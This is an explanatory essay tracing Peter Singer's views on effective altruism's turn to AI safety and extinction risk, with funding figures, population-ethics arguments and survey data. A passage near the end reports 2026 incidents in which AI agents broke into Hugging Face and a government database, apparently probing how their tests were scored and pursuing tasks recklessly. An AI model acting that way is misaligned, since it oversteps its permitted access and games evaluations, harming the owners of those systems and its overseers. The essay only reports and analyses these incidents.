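# Peter Singer's reservations about effective altruism's turn to AI and existential risk

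## What was effective altruism's turn to existential risk, and how bad does Singer think extinction would be?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members often give part of their income to charities backed by strong evidence, or choose careers for the good they can do. Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher who taught for many years at Princeton, made one of the movement's founding arguments in 1972.

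From about 2015 Singer also criticized the movement from within. As more of its attention went to the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity, he said that effective altruists were giving too much weight to that danger and to the far future generally. He never rejected the case for caring about the far future, and in October 2026 he publicly defended effective altruists' work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of his reservations concern what money can achieve, and others concern how a movement grows. Both kinds depend partly on how bad human extinction would be, and Singer has been unsure about that for decades.

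### From the drowning child to the far future

Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1971, while refugees from the war in Bangladesh were starving, and published it in 1972. Its best-known case is a child drowning in a shallow pond. You are walking past and can wade in and save the child, but doing so would ruin your clothes and shoes. Almost everyone agrees that you should, even if other people stand around the pond and do nothing. *Effective Altruism* (2023), the Center for Reducing Suffering's introduction to the movement, adds a version in which the child is a kilometre away, which seems to change nothing. Singer himself concluded that a child dying of hunger or disease on another continent has the same claim on us. His principle is that when we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.

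Singer's argument took a long time to reach the general public. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019) for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Singer recalled that philosophy students read the essay in anthologies but the general public hardly knew it. Then Princeton hired him, opponents of his views on euthanasia for disabled newborns staged protests, and the New York Times Magazine invited him to explain himself. He chose to write about global poverty. That article and a second one led to his book *The Life You Can Save* (2009) and a charity of the same name. Robert Wiblin told Singer that he would be unlikely to be at 80,000 Hours without Singer's work. Singer told Big Think that he would never have expected the movement to grow as big as it did.

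The 1972 principle doesn't mention distance, and Singer treats distance in time much as he treats distance in space. In the 2019 interview he endorsed the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that the good of any being matters as much as the similar good of any other. He applied it to people living in a future century, and said we may discount their good only because we are uncertain about it.

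Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, builds on that step. Strong longtermism is the view that this is the overriding priority. The usual argument uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Since the future could contain enormously many lives, even a small reduction in the chance of losing it can have a higher expected value than a large and certain benefit now. This explains the interest in existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Extinction is the clearest example, and a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be another.

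### The turn in figures

In 2015, the London Review of Books article *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* described the effective altruism movement by citing groups such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, Singer's The Life You Can Save and Animal Charity Evaluators. Most of that list concerns poverty and animals, though the article's title alludes to the threat from AI. Alexander Berger, who now runs the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), joined it to research global public health. He was at first a bit sceptical of its interest in AI, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

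According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One reason it gives for the urgency is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its spending on biosecurity, which covers another possible cause of extinction, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

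Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up by more than half on the previous year, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI safety therefore received roughly a third of the total, and its share was rising. The newsletter *August 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the pledge organisation Giving What We Can that effective giving as a whole totalled about $2 billion in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants would be a little over a sixth.

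Funding for the global poor did not shrink as funding for existential risk grew. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and thinks its 2026 total may approach or exceed $1 billion, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026). Most of the increase comes from the same funder, Coefficient Giving, which in July 2026 raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) calls this a one-off surge, so the two causes may not remain nearly equal in funding after 2026.

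### Peace, a war that kills 99 per cent, and a war that kills everyone

The child in the pond in Singer's 1972 argument already exists and has a life to lose, whereas most of the possible loss from extinction concerns people who have not yet been conceived. The argument does not settle whether their never existing would be a loss.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit, whose teaching at Oxford introduced Singer to the problem, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to say the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

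A war that killed 99 per cent of the eight billion people alive would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so the first 7.92 billion deaths are about 99 times as bad as the last 80 million. The total view instead ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, so happy lives that never begin count as a loss. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild and have descendants, but not if they too were killed. If those descendants would have numbered only 100 billion, the last 80 million deaths would mean the loss of more than twelve times as many lives as the first 7.92 billion.

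Singer gave much the same reason when the economist Tyler Cowen questioned him in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). He said that extinction is worse than the loss of most of the species because survivors might repopulate. Beyond that, he saw nothing special about the number of minds reaching zero. In his view, the existence of happy aliens too far away ever to reach us would not make extinction less bad, since the same amount of happiness would still be lost.

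The total view implies that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people who flourish, because total wellbeing could be larger. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. In the 1970s Singer tried to defend something like a person-affecting view instead, and Parfit replied in the same volume with criticism that Singer still called devastating in a 2019 conversation with Wiblin and colleagues. Singer more or less dropped the attempt. By his own account, he has been uncertain ever since, with some sympathy for the total view because it is coherent and he has no better alternative. He was even inclined to think that we may have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion and distrust our intuitions about such strange choices.

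### The essay of 2013

Singer's firmest statement on extinction, written with two co-authors, appeared in August 2013, before any of his public doubts. In *Preventing human extinction*, Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) proposed measuring a risk by multiplying its probability by the badness of the outcome. They put the odds of an extinction-sized asteroid this century at about one in a million, and listed engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as other threats. The list does not name AI. They pointed out that humanity had already lowered some of these risks, for instance by tracking asteroids and watching for disease outbreaks, and could do more of the same. As a first step, they wanted research into the risks, since hardly anyone had studied them systematically.

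They agreed with Parfit that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but that the worst thing about extinction would be that no future generations followed. They gave the example of the Toba supervolcano, which erupted about 70,000 years ago and may have brought our ancestors close to extinction. If it had killed them all, the suffering of those who died would seem trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 3,000 generations and 100 billion lives that have followed.

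Beckstead and colleagues also answered the person-affecting view. Its defenders say that existence cannot benefit anyone, because a person who never exists is not there to be deprived. But existence can be bad for someone, such as a child who will suffer from several painful diseases and die very young. If existence can harm people but never benefit them, having children seems wrong, because every birth carries some risk of misery with no benefit to the child to offset it. A few pessimists accept that conclusion, but Beckstead and colleagues took it as a reason to think that existence can be a benefit. The argument challenges the person-affecting view, though its defenders could reply that the interests of the parents, who already exist, might justify a small risk to the child.

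The questions the essay left open matter as much as its claims for understanding Singer's later remarks. Beckstead and colleagues expressly declined to say how high a priority preventing extinction should be, how much to spend on it, or how it compares with helping the global poor. They even wondered whether improving the lives of people alive today might be the best protection.

They also assumed, based on moral and intellectual progress over the last two centuries, that the future would be good. Parfit was more guarded. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Singer thinks the assumption is weakest on the treatment of animals. He told Cowen in 2023 that he had long expected countries to pass through factory farming on the way to something more humane,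 but had become less confident because he had seen so little progress in the 48 years since his book *Animal Liberation*. Anyone who gives animal suffering as much weight as Singer does has to subtract it from whatever good extinction would destroy.

### The extinction chapter of 2015

Two years after the essay, Singer (2015) ended *The Most Good You Can Do*, his book about effective altruists, with a chapter on human extinction. This time his list of dangers includes superintelligent AI, along with asteroids, nuclear war, natural and deliberate pandemics, runaway warming, self-replicating nanotechnology and exotic physics experiments.

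The chapter gives more space to the other side of the population question. One may object that early death is tragic because it cuts off a person with plans and goals, and people who are never born have none. Singer set out what he calls the prior existence view, which holds that we ought to make life as good as possible for beings who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, but have no obligation to bring others into existence. This view fits the common belief that nobody has a duty to have children, even children who would be happy.

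Singer's recommendation works on either view. He wrote that we should all be able to agree on steps that reduce the risk of extinction and are also highly effective at helping sentient beings who exist now. Eating fewer animal products spares animals, cuts greenhouse gases and makes a new virus less likely to evolve in a crowded farm. Educating and empowering women might lower the chance of nuclear war and would help stabilise population. Longtermists ask for a good deal more than this, because his recommendation doesn't support measures whose benefits all lie in the far future.

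Gail Merten, reviewing *The Most Good You Can Do* in 2016, thought that the compromise failed. She argued that people who care only about the quality of lives disagree with people who also care about their number over what avoiding extinction is worth, and that no one can sensibly address both groups at once. She also noted that Singer called $1 million per life saved a relatively modest price for protection from asteroids, although elsewhere in the book saving a life with mosquito nets costs as little as $2,500. At those prices the nets save 400 times as many lives for the same money, so an argument for putting asteroids first would have to rely on future lives. Merten's first objection is weaker, because a policy that both groups can support is useful even if they still disagree.

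### Replacement by other minds

Near the end of the same chapter, on page 176, Singer took literally Bostrom's definition, which refers to intelligent life that began on Earth and so would include machines that our species built. The replacement of humanity by another form of conscious intelligent life is therefore "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic." Singer compared this to our own rise, which was bad for chimpanzees but may prove to have been good overall. He added that even if the machines killed every living human, those deaths would be a very small part of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom see in the end of all intelligent life. On this account, whether an AI would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, itself included, matters more than whether it would be friendly to humans. Singer saw some reason for hope, because if a strong capacity for reasoning makes it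 easier to take an impartial view, superintelligent beings might do the most good they can without any special effort from us.

The passage compares sizes of loss and does not treat the killing of eight billion people as unimportant. The comparison also depends on our replacements being conscious. In 2023 Singer agreed with Cowen that the language models of the day were not sentient. If machines with no experiences replaced us, they would have no wellbeing to offset the loss of ours, so on the total view the loss would be complete.

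Cowen tested the same idea with aliens who might do away with humanity because they would be happier on Earth than we are. He said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on their side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer answered. Singer first imagined aliens who are wiser than us, give human interests full weight and still conclude that a better world has no room for us. Cowen then asked about aliens who are only happier, not wiser. Singer kept his answer, because he does not put loyalty to his species above the general good, but he conceded that he would not know what to do if there were no common measure of happiness. In his 2015 book he had denied that replacement is in itself a catastrophe, but in 2023 he went further and said he would help bring it about if the calculation were right.

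Singer returned to the subject in June 2025, when Daniel Faggella interviewed him on The Trajectory (2025). The interview, *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, is part of a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. That question makes sense only if a successor to humanity could be worth having, as Singer granted in 2015.

### Is the value of the future an open question?

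When Wiblin and colleagues asked Singer about longtermism in 2019, he called the argument for it strong, practical problems aside. He did not claim to know that the total view is true, but he argued that anyone who is unsure has to give it significant weight. With so many lives at stake, he thought, some weight is enough to make the argument strong.

As a rough calculation, if ten billion people are born every century and the species survives for the billion years Singer mentioned, there will be 10<sup>17</sup> future lives. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that such lives count must still give them the weight of 10<sup>15</sup> lives, more than 100,000 times the number of people now alive. "I accept that argument," Singer said, but he doubted that anyone knew how to reduce the risk from AI.

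Singer later sounded more reserved. In his column *The Hinge of History* (2021), he warned against making extinction risk humanity's overriding concern, and in 2024 he told the New York Times that how extinction compares with present tragedies is "still an open question".

Singer's statements from 2019 and 2024 are consistent on population ethics. In neither year did he claim to know how much the loss of unborn people matters. The statements differ on what to do while that question is unsettled. By the 2019 reasoning, the longtermist doesn't need to settle it, because a modest chance that future lives count is enough to give extinction enormous weight. Anyone who still accepts that reasoning cannot rank extinction below present suffering just because the question is open.

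Singer seems to distrust expected-value reasoning without having an argument against it. Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second, equally happy Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Expected value favours taking the bet, and Singer called the problem "somewhat baffling". In July 2024, answering written questions on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion board, he wrote that he was not against longtermism at all. But one reader asked where a person who maximises expected value can stop before the conclusions become absurd, and gave the astronomical value of reducing existential risk as an example. Singer had no good answer, and described the one he had as "more pragmatic than principled".

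Another reader asked whether Singer gives weight to moral theories that he does not hold. He replied that in practice he does not, and gave the example of the theory that torture is always wrong. That fits poorly with his 2019 argument, which relied on his uncertainty between theories, although he may see a difference between a theory he finds hardly credible and a question on which he is torn.

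## Why did Singer doubt that money spent on AI risk would do much good, and what does he say now?

Spending money on AI risk helps only if it reduces the danger, however much weight one gives to future lives. Effective altruists use the word "tractability" for how much extra money or work would reduce a problem. Between 2015 and 2024, Singer doubted at various times that AI was likely to destroy humanity, that it could do so soon, and that anyone knew how to prevent it. He sometimes failed to separate these doubts, but they call for different replies. For example, a survey of experts might change his mind about the likelihood without showing him what to fund.

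### Asteroids, owls and a reason to start thinking

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews asked Singer which of the existential risks in *The Most Good You Can Do* concerned him most. Singer picked asteroids because he could see what to do about them. Astronomers can find out whether an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, NASA was already looking, and engineers could then work out how to deflect it. He thought tighter security might help against bioterrorism, though the best strategy would be hard to find. He found it very hard to see what anyone could do at that stage about the risk of an AI takeover.

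Singer discussed how likely the danger from AI was, and when it might come, in *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?*, a column published by the World Economic Forum in April 2016. A month earlier, the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Around the same time, Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that learned from users' messages, and had to turn it off after users taught it racist ideas within 24 hours. Singer repeated Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, might outsmart any attempt to turn it off.

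Bostrom and Vincent Müller had asked AI experts when machines would reach human-level intelligence. The median estimate was a 50 per cent chance by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Most respondents expected superintelligence within another 30 years. Singer told his readers not to take these estimates too seriously, because only 31 per cent of the experts had responded and AI researchers have an incentive to exaggerate what their field will achieve.

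Singer still saw a case for starting to think now about how to design AI that respects the interests of all sentient beings. He ended by advising readers not to be like the sparrows in Bostrom's fable, who want an owl to help with their nests and set off to find an owl egg before anyone has worked out how to tame an owl.

In *How To Do Good*, a 2017 HuffPost interview, Linch asked Singer whether he agreed with Parfit that the risks to humanity's survival now matter most. Singer said it depended on how likely we are to be able to reduce those risks and on how much weight we give to people who may never exist. He thought work on reducing the risks was good, but he wasn't prepared to call it the most important thing to do right now.

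### Which number in Bostrom's sum does Singer doubt?

The two conditions that Singer gave in 2017 match the two numbers in a well-known calculation of Bostrom's. In a talk that Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* quoted in August 2019, Bostrom said that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth more than 100 times as much as saving a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in 100 million. If the future holds at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, then

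10<sup>16</sup> lives × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives,

which is 100 million. No ordinary charity can compete with that, and the cut in risk looks almost too small to argue about.

Singer doubted that the money would reduce the risk from AI. In December 2019 he told Wiblin and colleagues that he accepted the argument from the vast number of future lives, and then compared AI with asteroids much as he had in 2015. We can estimate the risk from asteroids and know what would lower it, but with a superintelligent AI, he said, it is "hard to be confident that anything that we do now" will be effective.

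Suppose that a research project is as likely to raise the risk by one in 100 million as to lower it by that much. It might raise the risk by speeding up the technology that it was supposed to make safe. The expected reduction in risk is then zero, and multiplying zero by 10<sup>16</sup> still gives zero, so the project has no expected benefit however large the future is.

But the doubt has to be nearly total to have this effect. If the odds are 51 to 49 in the project's favour, the expected cut in risk is 2 per cent of one in 100 million, which still comes to two million lives. Saving that many people with mosquito nets would cost $5 billion at $2,500 per life, the low figure in Singer's 2015 book. Wiblin put roughly this point to Singer, suggesting that some people, such as leading machine learning researchers or officials who set nuclear policy, surely have a better than 50-50 chance of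 making a catastrophe less likely. "Yes, that's certainly true," Singer replied, though he added that it varied with the risk.

By Bostrom's arithmetic, that concession gives longtermists most of what they need. Singer could answer that "better than 50-50" is hard to check, or that a calculation so sensitive to a guess shouldn't decide where money goes. The second answer would question expected-value reasoning itself, and he admitted in 2024 that he has no principled point at which to stop following it.

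### "Rather speculative long-termism"

Singer's doubts about the timing of AI risk were strongest in 2018. In an interview published that June, *Philosopher Peter Singer on AI, Transhumanism and Ethics* (Danaylov, 2018), he said, as Oxford Political Review later quoted him, that AI smart enough to take us over was perhaps 50 to 100 years away, "which still gives us time to think". He thought climate change, global poverty and population growth were far more immediate. He also said that he lacked real knowledge of the subject and was reporting what others had told him.

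The near end of Singer's range, fifty years from 2018, was 2068. That is close to the dates implied by Bostrom and Müller's survey of experts, whose estimates Singer had told readers not to take too seriously. The experts' answers imply superintelligence by about 2070 to 2080 if human-level AI arrived on their median schedule. So Singer's disagreement was mostly about what to do in the meantime.

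In his best-known comment on the subject, Singer told the Oxford Political Review that the movement had "moved too far" and that arguably too many resources were going into "rather speculative long-termism". He also worried about how narrow the movement would become. In another interview from the same period, he said it was excellent if some people wanted to donate to AI safety, but he didn't think it was worth investing in on a large scale, because it was hard to know how likely the danger was or how we could prevent it. He said we did not know enough to divert any funds from the existing charities.

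The Oxford Political Review article argued the opposite, that AI safety deserves donations even at the expense of charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. It judged the likelihood by Singer's own standard, that an existential risk of 1 per cent would definitely be worth reducing. The experts in Bostrom and Müller's survey gave an 18 per cent chance that the arrival of human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, meaning an existential catastrophe. The article anticipated Singer's complaint about response rates and incentives, and answered that even the most generous correction would leave the figure above 1 per cent.

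That answer holds up against the objection about the response rate. If every expert who ignored the survey had put the risk at zero, the average would fall from 18 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. The figure also assumes that human-level machines get built. If there is only an even chance of that, the risk is about 2.8 per cent, still almost three times Singer's threshold. But this arithmetic can't correct for experts who don't know the answer, and 18 per cent was a guess about something that had never happened. Singer's complaint in 2016 was also about the predicted dates. Wanting to promote their field would lead researchers to predict earlier dates, but it is less obvious why it would lead them to say that their work might end in catastrophe.

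These figures record what some researchers believed before 2016. Many experts have since shortened their forecasts, so the figures are out of date, but the reasoning has held up better.

Even if the risk were 18 per cent, it would not follow that money can reduce it. The rebuttal's separate argument on this point was that not knowing how to prevent a disaster is a reason to do research, not to withhold support, since any solution will come from research. One of its examples was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. Another, generative adversarial networks, is a poor example, because people use that technique mainly to produce realistic images and similar data.

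Singer can hardly reject the argument outright, since his 2013 essay with Beckstead and Wage called for research on the same grounds. But ignorance justifies research only where research has some prospect of success, and it doesn't determine how much to spend. A few dozen good researchers might exhaust the promising ideas in a young field, or their work might show that the field needs thousands more. In 2019 Singer objected to investing "on a large scale", and the rebuttal never showed that the field could use that much money well.

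### Could the work wait?

The article also called it odd that Singer took comfort in the problem being 50 to 100 years away, since he holds that distance in time has no moral weight in itself. It suggested that he thought a longer wait would give humanity a better chance of dealing with the problem, but argued that if people always put the work off because there is time left, they will eventually run out of time.

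Singer gave a better version of his argument that December. Some machine learning researchers had told him that human-level AI was still about 50 years away. If so, he said, in 20 or 30 years we would know more about how it would come about, and so about how to align its values with ours. On this argument, safety research done before anyone can describe the machines may turn out to address the wrong ones, and the same money would buy more useful research once their design is clearer.

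The argument works only if the forecast is roughly right. Wiblin pointed out that researchers' forecasts ranged from ten years to a hundred, and wanted at least some people working on the problem as insurance. Singer said he was in no position to tell those with short forecasts that they were wrong, and did not object to their trying to prevent bad consequences. He called this "a relatively modest kind of investment". An insurer would ask for more than that if the loss were large and its date uncertain, but by the end of 2019 he and Wiblin disagreed more about how much of the work to fund than about whether to fund it.

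Singer was willing to act against harms that were still far off. In 2017 Linch asked him why anyone should put climate change ahead of malaria, when about as many people were dying of each. Singer's main answer was that malaria deaths were falling, while climate change could kill or displace tens or even hundreds of millions of people within decades. He must have seen AI differently because cutting greenhouse gases was a known remedy for climate change, and in 2017 he knew of nothing comparable for AI.

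His doubt also didn't extend to existential risk in general. When Arden Koehler asked him in the same 2019 conversation what share of the movement's resources should go to longtermist causes, he wouldn't name a percentage, but he thought a very significant proportion would be quite reasonable. He had in mind asteroids, pandemics, climate change insofar as it threatens our existence, and above all nuclear weapons, which he described as risks that are here now.

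### An interesting problem, and a demand for certainty

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Tyler Cowen asked Singer on Conversations with Tyler whether there was too much emphasis on existential risk from artificial general intelligence. Singer said he thought so, though he was no expert on the risk. He suggested that this was because many people in AI like this kind of problem, and aligning a superintelligence with human values is in some ways more interesting than helping people in extreme poverty or animals in factory farms. He also repeated that he was unsure whether we can make a positive difference to the very long-term future.

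The explanation may be right, but it doesn't show how large the risk is, because people can be drawn to a problem because they find it interesting and also be right that it is urgent. However, if clever people would have worked on alignment anyway, an outsider can infer less about the work's importance from how many of them do it.

Five days after that recording, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety lists Singer among the signatories. If he signed at the launch, he did so within a week of telling Cowen that effective altruists overemphasised the danger. The two positions are compatible, because the statement is about the world's priorities, and a person can think that governments do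 far too little about a risk while a small movement gives it too much of its attention. But someone who believed that nothing could be done about AI risk would have no reason to call for reducing it, so the signature suggests that when he signed, Singer's doubt that the risk could be reduced was no longer complete, if it ever had been.

In November 2024, David Marchese asked Singer about longtermism in a New York Times interview, *Peter Singer* (Marchese, 2024). Singer said that he would put the distant future first if he were sure of preventing more suffering there than he could prevent today, but that "we don't have that certainty". Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because nobody is certain that a given mosquito net will save a life either. The movement has always worked with probabilities, as the Oxford Political Review article noted five years earlier. Later in the same answer,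 Singer used a weaker standard, saying it could be reasonable to focus on the present because we can have greater confidence in what we are doing there.

Marchese then asked about someone who ignores a fire in the yard because they are busy inventing a fire retardant that might save millions. Singer would put out the fire, because you can be highly confident of doing good and "you can put out the fire and go back to your work" tomorrow. That is sensible for the inventor, who loses only an evening, but it is less helpful for donors. Money they spend on nets is no longer available for research, and they face the same choice every year.

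### What the post of October 2026 concedes

Singer's most recent statement is much warmer. The US Department of War had posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Trump administration had accused the movement of promoting AI doom. Singer responded in his newsletter on 20 October 2026 with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). The post is written in the first person as Singer, although its metadata lists Suzi Jamil as the author.

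Singer wrote that the effective altruism movement "has been right for some time about AI", because it warned a decade ago that AI would not necessarily follow our wishes. As evidence he cited that year's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and the Australian government's Medicare database, and Anthropic's agents were responsible for others. He praised people who committed themselves to neglected causes like AI safety before ChatGPT existed. He also wrote "I am not an AI doomer", and said he believed AI can go well.

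Here Singer concedes a good deal about likelihood and timing. In 2018 he thought there was still time to think about AI taking over, and in 2019 he thought it made sense to wait 20 or 30 years for a clearer view of the problem. In 2026 he credits those who didn't wait. His own column about the sparrows, from ten years earlier, was one of the early warnings.

The break-ins show that AI agents can override what people want from them, as the movement had warned, but not how likely that is to end in catastrophe. In August the evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was being scored. Anthropic judged in September that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Neither investigation described a propensity to want to destroy humanity,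 which is how Singer's post describes misalignment.

In the post, Singer doesn't say whether AI safety should get more money than it does, or how to divide money between AI, poverty and animals. He neither repeats nor withdraws what he told Cowen in 2023. That is unsurprising, since he was replying to a hostile government and defending the whole movement. He also doesn't claim that safety work has made anyone safer. The closest he comes is saying that effective altruists inspired leaders at AI labs to call for pacing the development of the most advanced systems, but such a call doesn't mean that the labs have shown restraint.

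The post's figures help show how much AI safety work would need to achieve. It credits effective altruists with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. At that price, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026 could instead save roughly 240,000 people. To do as much good for people alive today, the safety spending would have to cut the risk of extinction by about three chances in 100,000. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't require settling population ethics.

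The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, had made a similar calculation four days before Singer's post. He wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than better theory. Like Bostrom's calculation, Gowers's depends on whether the work would achieve the stated reduction in risk, but the reduction needed to justify spending a billion dollars is now large enough for people to argue about with evidence.

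The evidence so far is thin. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, safety work was not the main reason the risk was low, and the risk may rise as the models improve. A review of one company can't show that safety work has been useless, and some of that work is meant for systems that don't exist yet. But Singer asked in 2015 what anyone could do to reduce the risk, and there is still no answer as clear as the one he could give for asteroids.

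## Why did Singer not want extinction risk to dominate effective altruism?

Singer expected fewer people to join effective altruism if it were known for its focus on extinction risk. He also worried about what people might excuse, or stop caring about, if they came to believe that humanity's survival outweighed everything else. Both concerns would remain even if money could reliably reduce the danger from AI.

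### The public face of the movement

When Wiblin and colleagues asked Singer in 2019 about the movement's biggest mistakes, he said its focus was too narrow. Some effective altruists wanted to concentrate on a small number of rich and sophisticated donors. Singer understood why, but he thought the movement could transform philanthropy as a whole, and most of the money given to charity doesn't come from billionaires. He would begin with global poverty, perhaps together with animals, to reach ordinary donors. He respected the work on existential risk and wanted it to continue, but he was troubled that it was close to becoming the movement's "public face", because a much narrower group of people would respond to it.

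Wiblin, whose own priority is existential risk, replied that the two causes need different kinds of movement. Work against poverty gains from every new member, he said, because almost anyone can contribute something useful. Reducing existential risk depends more on a few people with influence over policy and international relations, and on donors who will do a great deal of research. Wiblin wondered whether one group should keep the name "effective altruism" while the other called themselves longtermists. Singer said, "That's a possibility," and thought it might help the other groups make their views clear.

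But Singer also thought that longtermists would benefit from a broad movement. When he first got involved with animal welfare, the people it attracted cared mostly about cats and dogs. He criticised that focus, but later saw some of them realise that farm animals suffer in far greater numbers, and usually worse. Those people went on to strengthen the organisations working for farm animals. In the same way, he thought, people who join effective altruism to help the poor will hear the arguments about the far future, and some of them may have the talent to do the research.

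A few leading longtermists did arrive by this route. In 2023 Singer told Walker, in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, that Toby Ord and William MacAskill had read his 1972 essay as philosophy students and remembered it. Both helped found effective altruism and later wrote books about protecting humanity's long-term future. But their example doesn't show how many ordinary donors would make the same move.

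Singer's memories of the animal movement also show a drawback of recruiting through the more popular cause. Campaigners against animal experiments used to hand out leaflets with pictures of puppies and kittens. Researchers would answer that 90 per cent of the animals in laboratories were rats, mice and the like, and many people then decided that the experiments didn't matter. The step from poverty to AI may be harder still. Caring about a dog's pain is already a reason to care about a pig's, but people who give to malaria charities because the evidence is strong may see AI safety as the kind of uncertain bet they wanted to avoid.

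Singer thinks an important cause can still be a poor way to introduce a movement, and he applies this to causes he champions himself. In July 2024, an EA Forum reader asked him what mistakes the animal movement might make over the next ten years. He warned against getting too far ahead of the public by talking about insect suffering, when it is hard enough to get people to care about chickens or fish.

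### Had effective altruists learned the lesson by 2024?

When a reader in the same session asked what effective altruism was getting most wrong, Singer said it placed too much emphasis on longtermism. "I'm not against longtermism at all," he added, because we do neglect future beings, just as we neglect distant people and animals. But he was concerned that people might think the movement was mostly about longtermism, which would keep it from becoming popular and from spreading what he considered its important message, that some ways of doing good are hundreds of times more effective than others. He thought effective altruists had learned this lesson and were talking less about longtermism than a couple of years earlier, but he said he could be wrong.

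He may have been right about the word, but effective altruists' interest in AI was still growing. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that global health and poverty clearly led in the movement's first survey of its members, in 2015. Animal welfare and AI risk were the only causes that members rated a higher priority in 2024 than in 2022. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety also doubled in the year after Singer's remark.

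Singer told Walker in 2023 that he was sceptical about putting most of the movement's resources into long-term goals, but not about taking a long-term view. Coefficient Giving probably still spent less than half its money on such goals in 2025, when about a third went to AI safety. A movement can also spend heavily on a cause without making it the first thing outsiders hear about.

Very few Americans had heard of effective altruism. Between February and April 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults. Twelve per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent said the same about "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Judging by respondents' own explanations, only 1 to 2 per cent knew what effective altruism was. Just 5 per cent said they had heard of longtermism, fewer than said so of the invented term.

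The general public, then, was unlikely to have the wrong impression, but the people the movement hopes to recruit might have had it. Awareness of effective altruism was higher among graduates of top universities, people with high incomes and people between 25 and 45. Some of them probably thought less of the movement because of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, promoted effective altruism before the company collapsed in 2022. Sixteen per cent of people had heard of FTX, compared with 6 per cent for GiveWell. Among people who knew about effective altruism, those who had also heard of FTX had a significantly lower opinion of the movement.

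By October 2026, when Singer defended effective altruism's record on AI, the Trump administration was accusing the movement of promoting AI doom. These opponents, at least, had come to associate the movement mainly with AI. The 2025 survey was too early to measure whether ordinary Americans now do the same.

### Does extinction risk put people off?

Singer's claim about public appeal is best supported by the evidence on donations. In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities asked half of the respondents how much they supported donations to each of ten causes, on a scale from -3 to +3. AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for last at 1.1, while cancer research came first at 2.4. Global health and farmed animal welfare both scored higher than AI risk, and the ranking had barely changed since the survey's first wave in 2024.

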